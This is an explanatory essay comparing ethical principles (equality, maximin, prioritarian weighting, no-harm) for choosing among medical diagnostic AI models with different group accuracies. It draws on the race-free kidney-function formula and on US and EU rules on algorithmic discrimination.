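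Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified, for example when one group has an entrenched advantage in the sharing of limited resources. US colleges have long spent far more on men's top sports than on women's, and most could not afford to spend as much on every team, so equality may require cutting the men's budgets. Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Developers could similarly hold back a model that works badly for one group to force improvements. But if a hospital did this with a useful diagnostic model, some of its patients' diagnoses would be missed. Mittelstadt and colleagues think it is usually inappropriate to remove an advantage in accurate cancer screening.

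### The best result for the worst-off group

Another principle, which goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, is to choose the option under which the worst-off group does best. In the worst-served group, the current model finds 780 cases, the narrowing model 830, the parity model 800 and the widening model 790, so by this principle the hospital should switch to the narrowing model. *MEDFAIR* suggests that this principle may suit diagnosis better than equal performance, because it more closely fits the medical duties to do good and avoid harm.

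This principle avoids the worst kind of levelling down, but it can still favour large losses in one group for tiny gains in another. If a fifth model found 831 cases in each group, the principle would favour it over the narrowing model, even though it would find only one more case in group B and 19 fewer in group A. A hospital could prevent this by also limiting the loss it will accept in any group, for example with a non-inferiority margin. It would then be combining principles, and it would have to justify the size of the limit separately.

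### Extra weight for the worse-off

Prioritarians also care most about the worse-off, but they count gains and losses to everyone. In the simplest version, each case found in group A counts as 1 and each case found in group B counts as w, where w is greater than 1:

value = cases found in A + w × cases found in B

The narrowing model scores 850 + 830w and the widening model 930 + 790w. The narrowing model finds 40 more cases in group B and 80 fewer in group A, so it scores higher only if w is above 2. The parity model can never score highest, because it finds fewer cases than the narrowing model in both groups.

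Every way of choosing a model implies some value of w, even though nobody knows the right one. A hospital that maximises the total number of cases found has set w at 1, and one that looks only at the worst-off group has in effect made w infinite.

It is harder to justify giving more weight to a case in group B. A missed cancer is as bad for a patient in group A as for a patient in group B, even if the model's average sensitivity is low in group B. Extra weight is easier to defend if people in group B are worse off in other ways, for instance because they tend to be diagnosed later or have less access to treatment. Evidence of this has to come from outside the model's test results, because the group with lower sensitivity is not always the more disadvantaged one.

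### No group made worse

In *Positive-Sum Fairness*, Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024) compare each new model with the current one and accept a wider gap between groups if overall performance improves and no group loses. They measure the change in overall performance and the change for the group that gains least. In the strict version, neither may be negative. Under that rule, the hospital should choose the widening model, which finds 30 more cases in group A and 10 more in group B, and reject the narrowing model.

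One study compared four networks on X-rays from the Boston collection, using 237,972 images for training and 3,403 for testing, with patients from five racial groups. The first was a standard network, and the second also received the patient's recorded race. The third learned to predict race as well as disease, and the fourth used gradient reversal to remove information about race.

For lung lesions, the network given race had a higher AUC than the standard one in every group, but the gap between groups grew. Gradient reversal narrowed the gap but left at least one group with a lower AUC than standard training did. A hospital that looked only at the gap would have chosen gradient reversal despite this harm.

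The evidence for harm is weaker than it seems, because the new model is judged by the group with the worst change. Suppose it is as good as the old one in all five groups, so that chance alone moves each group's measured AUC up or down. The probability that at least one group appears to lose is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Belhadj and colleagues excluded only groups with fewer than five images with a finding or fewer than five without it, so some of their estimates may be based on very few patients. A fairer test would check whether any group lost more than a margin set in advance.

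Tan and colleagues defend the no-harm rule by arguing that reducing a model's performance for any group is unacceptable in clinical diagnosis, because doctors have a duty to avoid harm. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness Without Harm* describes a related view, called preference-based fairness, under which each group should get the model it would choose for itself.

The main objection is that the rule protects whichever model a hospital used first. If the hospital already used the narrowing model, the rule would also forbid moving to the widening model, because that would lose 40 cases in group B. Neither model could replace the other, even though the patients are the same. If the current model does well for group A mainly because its developers collected most of their data from that group, the rule preserves that advantage too.

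Defenders of the rule can reply that withdrawing a benefit from patients who already have it is worse than failing to provide it. Many doctors think this way, but the argument is harder to apply to a screening model, whose future patients have not yet received anything. Belhadj and colleagues accept that the rule may favour larger groups and does not make a model fair in an egalitarian sense, and they recommend using it alongside other measures.

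The principles disagree about both the proposed switch and the best model overall:

| Principle | Switch from the current to the narrowing model? | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | Yes | Parity model |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Yes | Narrowing model |
| Minimum sensitivity of 80% in every group | Yes | Narrowing model |
| Extra weight for group B, w = 1.5 | Yes | Widening model |
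| Extra weight for group B, w = 3 | Yes | Narrowing model |
| No group made worse | No | Widening model |

Only strict equality leads to the parity model, yet many fairness methods train models towards exactly that goal.

### When care is scarce

A correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another, but a bed or an organ given to one patient is unavailable to others. *MEDFAIR* therefore considers parity between groups more important when hospitals ration limited resources, such as places in intensive care.

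Suppose a ward has 100 beds for 200 patients, 100 each from groups A and B, who would all benefit equally. A model that underestimates the needs of group B gives 65 beds to group A and 35 to group B. Correcting the model moves 15 beds from group A to group B, so each group gets 50. The ward still treats 100 patients, so this is not levelling down. A prioritarian would approve the change for any w above 1, but the no-harm rule would block it, which shows that the rule is badly suited to rationing.

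Parity here means that patients with the same need have the same chance of getting a bed. If group A had 120 of the patients who would benefit and group B had 80, the fair shares would be 60 and 40 beds. The dilemma returns if patients in one group benefit more from a bed than patients in the other, because equal chances would then save fewer lives.

Whether a diagnostic model also rations care depends on how a hospital uses it. If software flags a collapsed lung on an X-ray and a radiologist reads every image anyway, a flag for one patient barely affects the others. If the same software decides which images the radiologist reads first, moving one patient up the queue moves others down. Flags can also lead to scans that the hospital can offer to only a limited number of people. A hospital should therefore ask which resources run short when the model flags more patients, and apply the stronger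 case for parity to that part of the decision.

### A precedent: the kidney-function equation

Medicine has already accepted a change in accuracy to remove race from a widely used calculation. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The result, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), is about 100 in a healthy young adult. A lasting value below 60 indicates chronic kidney disease, and US patients can start building up transplant waiting time at 20 or below.

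The standard 2009 formula multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159 because Black participants in the studies behind it had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function. The multiplier would have raised a Black patient's eGFR from 18 to 20.9, just too high for the waiting list.

In 2021 Inker and colleagues published a version of the kidney function formula without race in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared the old and new formulas with direct measurements of kidney function in people whose data they had not used to develop either formula.

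| | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, 2009 formula | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Median error, 2021 formula | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| Within 30% of the measured value, 2009 formula | about 85% | about 90% |
| Within 30% of the measured value, 2021 formula | about 87% | about 87% |

By the last measure, the gap almost closed because the result improved by about 2 points for Black participants and fell by about 3 points for everyone else. But the difference between the groups' median errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5 units. Many fairness methods similarly make results more equal on one measure and less equal on another. The researchers also tested the simplest fix, which was to drop the multiplier from the old formula, but this underestimated kidney function in Black participants by 7.1 units.

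A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the new formula in 2021. One argument was that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology, so a single multiplier could not suit everyone a clinic recorded as Black. Another was that the multiplier could delay a diagnosis or a referral for transplant. The task force also wanted a formula that would not disproportionately affect any one group.

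Critics pointed out that the new formula makes most non-Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they are, which can delay their diagnoses. For Black patients, a lower estimate can lead doctors to reduce a drug dose unnecessarily or reject a healthy kidney donor. European kidney specialists advised their laboratories not to adopt the formula because it would have made estimates less accurate for most of their patients.

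Inker and colleagues eased the conflict by adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, which made the race-free formula more accurate and shrank the difference between the groups.

The largest consequence so far concerns rationing. In 2023 the US transplant network began requiring hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost because of race-based formulas. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,000 patients had been credited with an average of about two years. Moving these patients up the waiting list moved others down. The network treated this as correcting an earlier wrong, which is a different justification from any of the principles above.

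The precedent is limited because the kidney equation is a short formula with a handful of inputs, not a learned representation. Its developers removed a visible term and refitted the formula, while a developer who trains a network to hide race often cannot tell how much information about race remains. Doctors could also debate the formula's effects on each group in published units, which few papers on fair diagnostic models allow.

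### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains that a 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers diagnostic AI, and hospitals must also take steps to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from these tools.

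The duty to look for risky tools covers those that use characteristics such as race or sex as inputs. An X-ray model that can infer race from the image has no such input, so a hospital could overlook it, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to its use.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, all concerning gender identity. The rest of the rule, including the provision on decision support tools, remains in force (Federal Register, 2026).

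A later change makes it less clear what counts as discrimination. In July 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces both laws, announced a rule ending liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act for "disparate impact", which means that a practice harms one group more than another without any intent to discriminate. HHS (2026) presented the rule as a return to equal protection. It took effect immediately, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. Title VI covers race, colour and national origin, but not sex or age.

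An unintended gap in missed diagnoses between racial groups is a typical disparate impact, so Title VI regulations now give patients less protection against it. It is unclear how far this affects duties under Section 1557. *HHS Restores Individual-Based Civil Rights* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the department's civil rights director said it would not press hospitals to sort people by race "to satisfy a statistic". A hospital that set different thresholds for different races would be intentionally treating patients differently, so it should get legal advice first. Methods that don't need the patient's race at diagnosis may therefore carry less legal risk, even where they lose more accuracy.

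The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. In draft guidance published in January 2025, it asked developers of AI-enabled devices to report performance for groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, and to explain how they dealt with bias. FDA guidance does not bind developers.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must check the device. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could affect people's health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to reduce those biases. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from December 2, 2027 to other high-risk systems.

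None of these rules sets a maximum gap between groups or a maximum loss of accuracy, so a hospital that complies with them may still have to choose between the model that narrows the gap and the one that widens it.

### Who should choose

Developers often make this choice without presenting it as one. When they set the weight on a fairness penalty or keep the model with the smallest gap, they also decide how many missed cases in one group to accept in exchange for a gain in another. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such questions should not be settled by mathematical convenience and call for local discussion of how much harm is acceptable.

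Surveys can inform that discussion but can't replace it. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked members of the public to compare algorithms that predicted skin cancer or reoffending. Of the definitions they tested, demographic parity matched people's choices best, but it suits diagnosis poorly when disease rates differ between groups. A survey about a real diagnostic model would need to show respondents how many patients each option affects, and patients may answer differently from the general public.

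The kidney equation suggests a workable way to divide the work. Researchers measured several options in each group, a task force of professional societies chose among them and published its reasons, and the transplant network decided separately how to share out organs. For a diagnostic model, developers could report the number of missed cases and false alarms per group for several models, including one trained in the standard way. A hospital committee of clinicians and patients could then choose the principle and the largest acceptable loss before seeing which model best meets those criteria.

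Local committees have drawbacks too. Two neighbouring hospitals could reach different answers, so a patient's chance of a correct diagnosis would depend on where they live. Under majority voting, a small group could lose every time, which is a reason to give each affected group a say and to require a minimum sensitivity that no vote can override. A national body could set that minimum, since small hospitals have too few patients to work it out themselves.
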